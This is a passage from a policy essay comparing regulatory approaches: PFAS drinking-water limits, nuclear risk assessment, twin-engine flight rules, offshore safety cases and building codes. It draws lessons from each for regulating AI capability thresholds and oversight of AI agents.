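Even so, the limit changes only when the EPA writes a new rule. If laboratories learn to measure 1 part per trillion reliably, a utility whose water contains 3 parts per trillion will still comply until the rule changes. This delay gives utilities time to plan, which many will need. Jones reports that 1,147 of the 10,129 water systems with complete test results from January 2023 to June 2026 had at least one sample average above 4 parts per trillion for PFOA or PFOS. Those systems serve about 54.7 million people, though not all of them drank water at that level.

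### The anti-backsliding clause in court

Water utilities and chemical companies challenged the 2024 rule in the D.C. Circuit. In May 2025 the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but drop those for the other chemicals. That September it asked the court to strike down the limits for those other chemicals on procedural grounds. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Seeks Vacatur of Majority of Biden-Era PFAS Regulations*, the agency argued that it had issued its decision to regulate them together with the final rule, and so had not given the public a proper chance to comment.

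Community groups replied that the EPA was trying to use the courts to get around the anti-backsliding clause, and that the Act does not let it withdraw a final decision to regulate. According to Liskow's *D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Bid to Partially Vacate PFAS Drinking Water Rule*, an earlier ruling from the same court, *NRDC v. Regan*, limits the EPA's power to reverse such decisions, which helps the groups' case.

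The court refused the EPA's request in January 2026, saying the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (quoted in Snider, 2026, *Appeals court rebuffs EPA's bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*). In March, it refused without explanation to split off and pause the dispute over the limits that the EPA wanted to drop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Motion to Sever Four PFAS Limits From Lawsuit* (2026). The limits have therefore survived, but neither order decided what the anti-backsliding clause forbids.

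The EPA then turned to ordinary rulemaking, with the two proposals of May 2026. The court heard arguments on the original rule on September 18, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. By November 21 the agency had finalised neither proposal.

NRDC, an environmental group defending the rule in court, argues in *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead* that the clause plainly bars the EPA from repealing or weakening a drinking water standard. The clause may be less help if the judges find that the EPA adopted the limits unlawfully, because there would be no valid standard to protect. A legislature that wants a ratchet to hold therefore has to take care over how the regulator adopts the first standard, which the regulator may be writing in a hurry.

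The later deadline for PFOA and PFOS would leave the limit at 4 parts per trillion, but people whose utility applied for and got the two-year extension could drink contaminated water for longer. A clause meant to prevent this should cover deadlines and exemptions as well as limits.

Money already spent may also make a limit hard to reverse. The utilities' associations want the EPA to reconsider the rule, but they asked the court to leave it in force in the meantime to avoid disrupting compliance work, according to WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026).

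### When any detectable capability triggers a duty

The drinking water law is designed to tighten limits over time and not loosen them, but the EPA must first review the evidence, propose a new limit and defend it, so the agency can stall. Under the Delaney clause, a better instrument or a new animal test could make a legal product illegal without anyone deciding that it had become more dangerous. Regulators had less room to stall, but they spent decades looking for ways around the results.

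An AI law would work like the Delaney clause if it required strict safeguards for any model with a detectable dangerous capability. Suppose a model completes a simulated cyberattack once in every 1,000 attempts on average. Evaluators would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a success in 10 attempts and about a 95 percent chance in 3,000. As computing became cheaper and evaluators ran more attempts, the same law would cover more models. Developers would have a reason to run as few attempts as possible. The lowest cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose is close to such a rule, since a single success is enough to reach it.

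The sensitivity-of-method rule suggests a better design. The law would first set the success rate that matters, such as 1 in 100, and then require a test that can detect it. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 attempts without a success. The law would also have to state that lower rates do not trigger the duty, or regulators would have the same trouble the FDA had with "no residue".

However, a rare success can be more harmful than a trace of dye. An attacker who can easily try 3,000 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may need only one success. The permitted rate should therefore depend on how many attempts a real attacker could make and how much damage one success would do.

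Nobody can yet set such a rate for biological weapons with much confidence, as Flemming said of carcinogens in 1960. In the meantime, a duty triggered by any detectable capability may be reasonable if it requires only a report and further testing, not a ban on release. The legislature could give the duty an expiry date, so that lawmakers would have to decide whether the evidence by then supports a numerical limit.

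## Nuclear plants and twin-engine aircraft, from fixed design rules to calculated risk

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for their likelihood to be estimated by counting them, so American regulators began by choosing which accidents a nuclear plant had to withstand, without estimating how likely each one was. In the 1970s engineers learned to calculate the chance of a meltdown, and regulators gradually let such calculations replace some of the fixed rules. Aviation regulators relaxed a fixed rule based on the engines' record, letting airlines fly twin-engine aircraft farther from an airport once that record was good enough.

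### Accidents chosen in advance

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American reactors until 1975, made designers assume certain severe accidents, called design-basis accidents, such as a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Designers had to show that the safety systems would keep radiation outside the plant below a limit, even if one of their components failed at the same time. The calculations used pessimistic assumptions, which left a safety margin, though nobody knew exactly how large it was.

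Regulators also required defence in depth. US federal regulations (eCFR) define this as at least two independent layers of protection, so that a plant never depends on a single layer, "no matter how robust". In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a thick containment building encloses the vessel.

These rules are deterministic, meaning they ignore how probable an accident is. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) contrasts them with risk-informed rules, which consider both probability and consequences. A regulator can apply deterministic rules without knowing how often pumps and valves fail. But a plant could survive every accident on the list and still be vulnerable to an unlisted one, such as a small leak that its operators misunderstand.

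### From a power cut to a meltdown

A probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare accident into steps that are common enough to measure. An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once every 33 years. It then needs at least one of its two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps. Each generator fails 2 percent of the time. If both fail, the operators have a few hours to restore power, and 10 percent of the time they don't manage it.

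The fault tree for the generators has two branches. They may fail separately, with a chance of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel, may also disable both, and here the analysts put the chance of that at 0.001. The chance of losing both generators is therefore about 0.0014, and the expected frequency of a meltdown by this route is:

0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.0000042 a year

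That is about 1 in 240,000. An analyst who forgot the shared cause would get about 1 in 830,000, which understates the risk by a factor of 3.5.

The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of every sequence that ends in serious damage to the fuel. The large early release frequency is a similar sum, but it covers only accidents that release a lot of radiation before people nearby can get away. Analysts usually give each input a range and combine these to get a range for the total. That range reflects only the sequences they thought to include.

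### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975. It examined two plants and estimated that a reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites.

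The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists the study's flaws as unsound comparisons of risks, incomplete data, faulty calculations and too little peer review. In 1977 the NRC set up an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated its margins of error. They praised the method but, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), criticised the "soothing tones" of the study's summary. The commissioners accepted the findings in January 1979 and told their staff to use risk assessments of this kind with caution. One official later said this had a chilling effect.

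Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as important dangers, while the design rules had focused on large pipe breaks. Official inquiries into the accident recommended that the NRC use risk assessment.

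The accident supported the study's ranking of the dangers much more than it supported the overall estimate of 1 in 20,000. A regulator could use the ranking to decide which valves and procedures needed attention, even if the overall estimate was badly wrong.

### Safety goals and plant-by-plant studies

The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of accidental death from other causes, or to their risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal limited the added risk to about 5 in 10 million a year.

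To check a plant directly against these goals, analysts would have to model the spread of radiation, evacuation and health effects. The NRC therefore uses simpler benchmarks, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage and a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a large early release. The agency used the goals to help decide whether to write new rules, and a plant did not break the law merely by exceeding them.

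In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to look for weak points specific to that plant, and it later extended the request to fires, earthquakes and other external hazards. The estimated core damage frequencies varied widely between plants, and many owners improved equipment or procedures as a result. In a 1995 policy statement, the commissioners called for more use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art supported it. They said risk assessment should complement the deterministic rules and the data behind it should be public.

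### Permission to add a little risk

The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* (1998) explains how a plant owner can use a risk assessment to request a change to the plant's licensed design or operation. The change must meet the limits for both core damage and early releases.

| Added core damage frequency per year | Added large early release frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
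| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it only if the plant's totals are below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for early releases |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the owner of the plant in the earlier example wants to take each generator out of service for longer repairs, which would raise each generator's failure rate from 2 to 3 percent. The chance of losing both would rise from 0.0014 to 0.0019, and the core damage frequency would rise by 1.5 in a million. The request would fall in the middle band, so the owner would have to show that the plant's total core damage frequency is low enough. But if the analysts had assumed that operators fail to restore power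 5 percent of the time instead of 10, the increase would be 0.75 in a million, and the request would fall in the easiest band.

The NRC says the boundaries are only indicative and it reviews a request more closely when the result is near a boundary. It also tracks the cumulative effect of changes. Otherwise an owner could make 20 changes that each added 0.9 in a million, for a total of 1.8 in 100,000, which is more than the NRC would normally consider in a single request.

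Even when the calculated increase in risk is small, the change must comply with existing regulations unless the owner is requesting an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan to monitor the results. Under the guide, owners must balance preventing meltdowns, containing them and limiting the harm. They must also protect against shared causes of failure and avoid relying too much on procedures to make up for a weak design. When they propose several changes together, they may not use better protection against earthquakes to offset a higher risk from more likely events.

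These conditions protect against errors in the risk model. If an assessment omitted flooding, it might show that a backup pump was almost useless, even though the pump could save the plant in a flood. The NRC had considered letting owners increase risk until a plant only just provided the legally required "adequate protection", but it decided to allow only small increases because the estimates were uncertain and safety problems were still emerging in a mature industry.

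### Whether calculated risk tightened or loosened the rules

Risk assessment at first led mainly to more duties. In 1984 the NRC required plants to prepare for a failure of the emergency shutdown system, and in 1988 it required them to prepare for a complete loss of alternating current, as in the generator example. Neither event was on the original list of design-basis accidents. The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, attributes both rules to what the agency had learned about risk from operating experience.

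The 1998 guide made it easier to loosen requirements than to add them. Owners choose whether to use it, so they can submit a risk assessment when it supports a cheaper way of running the plant. The guide also expects them to look for places where the requirements should be stricter, but they have little financial reason to find any. Under its Backfit Rule, the NRC must usually show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially improve safety and justify the cost. An owner asking to loosen a requirement has to show only that the added risk is small and that the other protections remain.

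Still, the relaxation was limited, and the NRC's confidence in the models had some basis. In 1998 the agency had not endorsed any standard for risk assessments and relied on peer review and its own judgement. By 2018, when it issued *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, it had endorsed a standard written by two engineering societies. Assessors can compare two plants more fairly if both risk assessments follow the same standard, though both may then repeat the standard's mistakes.

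Fong and Dube note that calculated risks for new reactor designs are typically at least ten times lower than for existing plants, which raised doubts about using the same thresholds for both. If a new reactor has a core damage frequency of 4 in 10 million a year, a change that added 9 in 10 million would more than triple its risk but still fall in the guide's easiest band. The plant's risk would remain far below the safety goal, but the public would lose much of the improvement. To keep such gains, a regulator would need a second limit, perhaps on the percentage increase in risk.

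### The licensing rules of 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write an optional licensing system suited to new types of reactor. The NRC affirmed the rule, known as Part 53, on March 25, 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and it took effect on April 29.

Part 53 requires a risk assessment or another systematic evaluation of risk. The eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (2026) adds that the operator must update the analysis at least every five years. In return, Part 53 drops some fixed rules for applicants. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), explains that Part 53 omits the general design criteria for older reactors and no longer requires designers to plan for every single failure if other measures provide defence in depth.

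The rules still provide some protection against a faulty model. Applicants must analyse design-basis accidents with deterministic, cautious methods and show that doses at specified places around the plant stay within 25 rem, roughly 80 years' worth of natural background radiation. For other accidents, they may not rely entirely on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure.

The eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) defines the duty to analyse quite exactly but sets no numerical risk limit. It requires the results to meet objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC, so the agency can decide how much risk to accept without rewriting the rule.

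A broader proposal in mid-2026 would define design-basis events partly by how often the triggering event occurs, so owners could drop some very unlikely events from their analysis. It would keep the existing rules on power loss and failed shutdowns. Owners of existing plants could use a calculated risk increase to show that they don't need the NRC's approval before making a change, provided the agency had accepted their risk model for an earlier purpose and the change preserved defence in depth and margins. In 1999 the NRC had refused to let owners use risk assessment for this, but expected that it might allow it one day.

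Under the same proposal, owners could also change the computer methods they use in safety analyses without separate approval if the NRC had approved their programme for testing those methods. The agency would review how owners decide whether a model is credible instead of reviewing each new model. Its staff argue that current rules discourage owners from adopting more accurate methods, and that designers of new reactors could update their models as they gain experience. Those designers also have the least operating data to test their models against, so mistakes in their approved programmes might go unnoticed the longest.

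Better measurement was only one reason for these changes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing (Executive Order 14300). The agency acknowledges that some of the proposed changes were not priorities before the order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026 alone. One would abandon a principle that had minimised people's radiation exposure for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026).

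In October, the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reports that the rule lets applicants reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy or War Department has tested, while the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial plant.

### What the accident record can confirm

American commercial reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years and had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island. That is a rate of 1 in 4,500 per reactor-year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 800. The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 falls within that range, but so does a risk ten times higher.

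Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Adding Chernobyl in 1986 and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 gives five major meltdowns, or 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so counting them as a single accident lowers the rate to about 1 in 6,700. Both rates are above the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000, but Chernobyl had a very different design, and many older reactors elsewhere did not meet American standards. The record cannot show whether a modern plant's calculated risk of 1 in a million is right.

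At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded both the generators that backed up the grid connection and electrical equipment that the plant needed at the same time. An event tree can include a shared cause like this, but only if analysts treat a large enough wave as a serious possibility. In 2012, more than 30 years after risk assessment came into regular use, the NRC still responded to the surprise with a fixed rule that required all American plants to prepare portable equipment for keeping the fuel cool after an extreme event, regardless of their risk assessment results.

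### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and the limit reduced the chance that, after one engine failed, the second would fail before the aircraft landed. It also forced twins to take indirect routes across oceans. Jet engines proved much more reliable, but the limit stayed the same for decades.

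In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve twin-engine aircraft for routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it issued guidance for 180 minutes. Airlines call these flights ETOPS, short for extended operations by twin-engine aircraft. Approval depended on how often engines shut down in flight across all aircraft with the same combination of airframe and engine. A 2007 regulation required a lower shutdown rate for routes beyond 180 minutes, and some aircraft now have approval for 330 minutes.

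The last column of the table assumes that the two engines fail independently and at a constant rate.

| Longest diversion | Target shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine stops during the longest diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | About 1 in 18,000 |

The FAA let airlines fly farther from an airport but required more reliable engines. If it had allowed 180 minutes at the old rate of 0.05, the chance of losing the second engine would have risen to 1 in 6,700. Requiring the lower rate kept that chance from rising.

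The method works because single shutdowns are common enough to count. The FAA normally expected 250,000 engine-hours of experience before approving a new combination for 120 minutes. At a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 hours, about 12 shutdowns would occur in that time. Independent failures of both engines during a 120-minute diversion would happen about once in 100 million flight-hours. Confirming that rate directly would take some 300 million flight-hours without such a failure, by the 3/n rule for clean test records.

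However, the calculation fails if one cause stops both engines. In 2001 a fuel leak stopped both engines of an Air Transat airliner over the Atlantic, and the plane glided to an airport in the Azores. Everyone survived. The FAA therefore requires airlines to have not only a low shutdown rate but also extra electrical power, fire protection that lasts for the whole diversion, and precautions against one mechanic making the same mistake on both engines.

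The FAA did not always require a service record. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes before the aircraft had carried any paying passengers. Boeing had designed the 777 for such routes and tested it in a programme that included 1,000 flights. By then the FAA had ten years of experience with earlier twins, so it knew which faults to test for.

### How an airline or aircraft can lose the permission

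The 2007 regulation requires an airline to keep calculating its engine shutdown rate over the past 12 months after approval. If the rate exceeds 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for routes with permitted diversions of up to 120 minutes, or generally 0.03 for diversions of up to 180 minutes, the airline must search for shared causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA can order corrections, shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw approval.

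Operators that exceed the limit do not automatically lose the permission, partly because a small fleet can exceed it by chance. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year accumulate 80,000 engine-hours. If their true shutdown rate is 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, they will average 1.6 shutdowns a year, but in about one year in five they will have three or more and exceed the limit of 0.03. Reviewers can distinguish bad luck from a fault, whereas an automatic ban would often punish operators for bad luck.

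In 2018 the FAA used its power to cut the permitted time for a whole type of aircraft, reducing the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. Compressor blades in these engines could crack, and if one engine failed, the other would have to run at high power, which could make its blades fail too. The FAA acted on evidence that the engines might not fail independently, without waiting for an aircraft to lose both.

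### Earning a longer leash for AI

An AI regulator could start with a similar fixed limit, for example by letting an AI agent work in a hospital's computer system for only 60 minutes before a person checks its work. It could extend the limit to 120 minutes once the rate of serious errors fell below a stated level, and shorten it again if errors rose. The regulator would need a precise definition of an error, complete logs, and a way to find unreported errors.

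Popular AI systems would build up experience quickly. A thousand agents working around the clock would complete 250,000 hours in about ten days. But those hours would all come from the same model in similar conditions. An AI permission should apply to a specific model, its tools and its safeguards, just as the FAA approves a specific airframe and engine together. After a major update, the developer could keep the permission only if it showed through tests that the old record was still relevant, much as Boeing had to do for the 777.

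Failures with a shared cause would be a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. If a second copy of the same model checks the first one's work, both may miss the same mistake. An event tree for AI misuse would also have to include attackers, who, unlike equipment such as diesel generators, change their methods after a failure.

Even a rough risk assessment could help a regulator find missing safeguards, as the 1975 study might have done for small leaks if plants had acted on it sooner. The regulator would need much stronger evidence to let a developer remove a safeguard. The NRC waited 23 years after that study before issuing its general guide for small increases in risk, and it still required plants to keep the barriers that would protect them if the calculation was wrong.

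## Offshore safety cases, pollution plans and leaking houses

Britain's offshore regulator relied heavily on calculated risk from the start and then pulled back, whereas American nuclear regulators took more than twenty years to decide how far to trust it. The British rules followed the July 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Leaking oil and gas vapour ignited, and 165 workers and two rescuers died, according to Pape's *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992).

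The rules at the time were prescriptive, so a company could comply by installing everything on a list without asking how a fire in one part of its platform might reach another. According to Whewell's *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, evidence to the public inquiry showed that nobody had understood or properly assessed the platform's hazards. Whewell later ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy after the disaster.

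### What a safety case must show

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that the operator of each installation should submit a safety case, a document showing that it has identified and suitably controlled the hazards that could cause a major accident. The case must also show that the company's management system sets safety objectives, states the performance required and checks whether staff deliver it. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date*, quote Cullen's advice that operators should audit themselves, and that the regulator should review a selection of those audits and carry out its own inspections.

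The 1992 regulations gave HSE a strong sanction it could use before anyone was hurt. Operators had to close any installation that did not have an approved safety case by November 30, 1995, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. safety cases*.

Operators also had to reduce the risk of major accidents to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under British law, this means taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a platform has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fire that would kill 50 people, and a fire wall would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the wall would prevent half a death on average. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. The operator would probably have to build the wall even if it cost £2 million, but not if it cost £50 million.

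HSE combined this duty with an upper limit on risk, an idea it had first used for nuclear plants. A risk above the limit is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for each worker. An operator whose workers face a risk of 1 in 500 must reduce it or stop work. If they face 1 in 5,000, the operator has met the limit but must still take every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk further. ALARP is supposed to keep safety improving beyond the minimum that the limit sets.

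### How the numbers took over

The regulations required quantitative risk analysis for some measures to protect people on board. HSE's first guidance also set a maximum frequency for accidents that would disable the temporary refuge, where workers shelter during an emergency. Operators had to calculate whether a platform met that limit, and Whewell recalls that they soon used calculations to justify almost everything else.

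Two experts could reach different conclusions from the same data. In the fire wall example, an analyst who put the chance of the fire at 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in 1,000 would value the wall at only £100,000. A £2 million wall would then cost 20 times its benefit, and the operator could argue against building it. Whewell says operators used such analyses to resist improvements, the opposite of what the law intended. Specialist consultants wrote many of the safety cases, often with little connection to the people who ran the platforms, and their calculations did not fully reflect conditions on each one.

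HSE first removed the refuge figure from its guidance and told operators to rely more on good engineering practice. Many kept submitting full calculations, because the law still mentioned them and HSE had said little about how else to demonstrate ALARP. In 2005 HSE removed the specific requirement for quantitative analysis from the regulations. Its later guidance recommended starting with a qualitative assessment and adding numbers only where they would help.

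HSE still considered the calculations useful for comparing options, which requires much less accuracy. If a fire wall would halve the deaths from a fire and a sprinkler system of the same cost would cut them by a fifth, the wall is the better choice whether the fire is expected once every 1,000 years or once every 10,000.

Safety cases were still long after the requirement was dropped. Thompson and Taylor, both consultants, describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages and a "tick box" approach to compliance. The number of regulations governing safety cases grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015, partly because of a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. Operators have to include information on washbasins and room temperatures as well as explosions. Thompson and Taylor suggest a shorter version that platform workers could use. They also point out that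 HSE accepts a safety case for the life of the installation and, once it has done so, can comment only on material changes or failures to follow the case.

### Norway's limit of 1 in 10,000

Norway analysed the risks of oil platforms before it set a limit on them. According to Preventor (2021), a Norwegian risk consultancy, analysts spent 8,000 to 10,000 hours on the world's first quantitative risk analysis of an oil platform, published in 1980, and recommended safety measures without using any limit. In 1981 the Norwegian regulator issued guidelines that set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for each type of accident. A platform that faced ten types of accident and only just met the limit for each would have a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. An AI law with separate limits for biological, cyber and other risks would also allow a combined risk higher than each separate limit, unless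 it limited their sum as well.

The regulator later required operators to set their own limits, which Norwegians call risk acceptance criteria. This fits the principle that the company running an installation is responsible for its safety, but *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) argues that the government should set them. One reason, given in Ersdal's presentation from inside the regulator, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, is that a major accident usually costs society more than it costs the company, so a weak limit is in the company's interest.

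Ersdal adds that many companies analyse whether their risk is within a limit when they already know it is well within it, which leads to no improvement. ALARP has not solved this problem in Norway, because it works only if someone in the company wants to find better measures. Companies often respond with cost-benefit calculations instead.

Under the presentation's proposal, the form of the rule would depend on how well people understand the risk. The measure of understanding would be whether separate teams get the same result, much like the test of agreement between AI assessors.

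| What happens when different teams analyse the same risk | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| They agree even when free to choose their methods and data | A numerical limit, or a specific required solution if knowledge is very strong |
| They agree only if they must use the same methods and data | Qualitative criteria, possibly with a numerical limit as well |
| They disagree, and the analysis can only describe the risks and compare options | Caution, with robust designs that can cope with surprises |

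Under this scheme, a regulator would start with caution, introduce numbers as knowledge improved, and finally prescribe solutions that everyone knows work. The last step would leave firms with less freedom, contrary to the common assumption that mature regulation gives them more.

Norway has not yet settled on a replacement. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, from the regulator now called Havtil, lists four options, ranging from general principles to more detailed requirements. Preventor advised against major changes before 2030, arguing that the present system works.

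### What the offshore accident record can show

The first official estimate of the British rules' effect came from an interim evaluation in 1995. It found that safety cases had cut the average risk to each worker by about 70 percent, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 to £1.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But the 70 percent came from a sample of the operators' own figures, so it shared the weaknesses that Whewell describes. The spending is more persuasive evidence that companies did more than write documents. Carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost an estimated £2.3 to £2.6 billion, about 80 percent of it spent on hardware.

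The accident record has been good since then. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, dates the last major accident with deaths on an installation to 1985 in Norway and 1989 in Britain. These dates exclude helicopter crashes, which killed 25 people in Norwegian operations in 1997 and 2016. Vinnem counts a dozen known major accidents elsewhere in the world over about ten years, not all of them fatal.

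Britain's last fatal major accident happened three years before the safety case regulations, so its clean record began before they could have had any effect. Norway used a different system and did about as well. Neither record is long enough to rule out a serious remaining danger. Norway had no fatal major accidents in the 36 years from 1986 to 2021. By the 3/n rule, that shows only that the rate was below about one every 12 years, assuming it stayed constant.

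Near misses provide more data than major accidents. Norway counts events such as gas leaks, fires and ship collisions that could have become major accidents if several safeguards had failed together. These events became clearly less frequent between 2005 and 2013, then stayed roughly level at about three a month until 2021. Oil and gas leaks and blowouts made up at least half of them every year. A count of deaths from major accidents on installations would not have shown the lack of progress after 2013, because it was zero throughout. But the regulator gets most of its figures from the industry, according to the Norwegian Government's *Risk, development and follow-up*, so it has to check that companies report their leaks.

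### Pollution plans

Factories release toxic chemicals every day and American plants report the amounts each year, so researchers can test whether planning rules reduce pollution much more easily than whether they prevent platform explosions. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, compared 14 states that had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals with others that had not. The rules required each plant to review its production processes and develop goals and procedures for reducing risk.

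The comparison subtracts the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose average releases fall from 100 tons to 60 at plants that must write pollution plans, and from 100 to 80 at similar plants in other states. The planning rule would then account for 20 tons of the 40-ton drop. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, which may be wrong if states adopt planning laws when their industries are already cleaning up.

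Bennear found that releases fell more at plants covered by the rules. A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in the design and timing of state programmes and also found strong evidence that these programmes can affect pollution. It also attributes a significant effect to the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, although a national law is harder to evaluate because it applies to every state at once.

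These results are encouraging for process rules, but they come from a favourable case. A plant that wastes less solvent also buys less, so planning may reveal savings that the company will pursue without further pressure. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a penalty for failing to plan would then be enough. The savings may also run out. If a plant has five cheap improvements to make, it may find four of them in its first plan and none in its third, yet still have to do the paperwork. AI safeguards against rare misuse mostly lose the developer money and users from the start, so a planning duty alone would probably achieve less.

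### An outcome nobody checked

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a code that set outcomes and took effect in January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and lower costs. Builders could still follow approved designs, but they could also propose an "alternative solution" if they showed it met the code. The same reform let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve buildings.

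The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, or damage to building elements". *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that the official method for checking this in houses was only nine lines long. Most of those lines referred to a standard laboratory test that builders did not have to use. By contrast, the code's section on structural strength came with detailed criteria, so inspectors focused more on strength.

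In the 1990s, buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with flat plaster walls and no eaves. Builders often fixed the outer panels directly to the timber frame, relying on sealant to keep rain out. Traditional designs let any water that got in drain or dry, but in the new houses, water that got past a joint stayed inside the wall. From 1995 the frame was often untreated timber, which rots quickly. Hunn and colleagues saw frames that had largely rotted within two years.

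Councils usually lacked the expertise to judge a new wall system. They could approve one if they were "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it complied, and they commonly accepted an appraisal from a research organisation as proof. The leading organisation had issued about 26 appraisals of wall systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific tests of whether those systems kept rain out. Many people told them the appraisals relied heavily on the manufacturers' sales literature. The appraisals also applied to individual products, but leaks tended to start where products met.

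No law required an inspection before the panels went on and hid the frame. Some councils also judged their staff by how many approvals they issued and how fast. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, and many builders thought it was the council's.

Some evidence of the danger existed abroad. Vancouver had stopped most construction with one type of sealed wall in January 1996, and North Carolina required drainage behind such walls from 1997. In New Zealand, owners worried about property values and many legal settlements were confidential, which kept others from learning about the leaks. In 2002 Hunn and colleagues estimated that repairing a decade's worth of affected apartments might cost NZ$120 million to NZ$240 million. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost for all affected homes built between 1992 and 2008 at NZ$11.3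 billion, or about NZ$270,000 for each of 42,000 homes. The number of homes was uncertain, ranging from 22,000 to 89,000.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) report in *Weathertight buildings* that many people regard the episode as the classic example of how not to use outcome rules. Layton cautions that the repair bill is not the net cost of the reform. The bill is only NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, and a full assessment would subtract the cost of leaks that would have happened under the old rules and count any benefits from innovation. Layton thinks the benefits could conceivably have exceeded the costs. There was little evidence for outcome rules in general at the time. Participants in the 2002 workshop that Coglianese and Nash reported on tended to prefer them to prescriptive rules, but acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured how well they worked.

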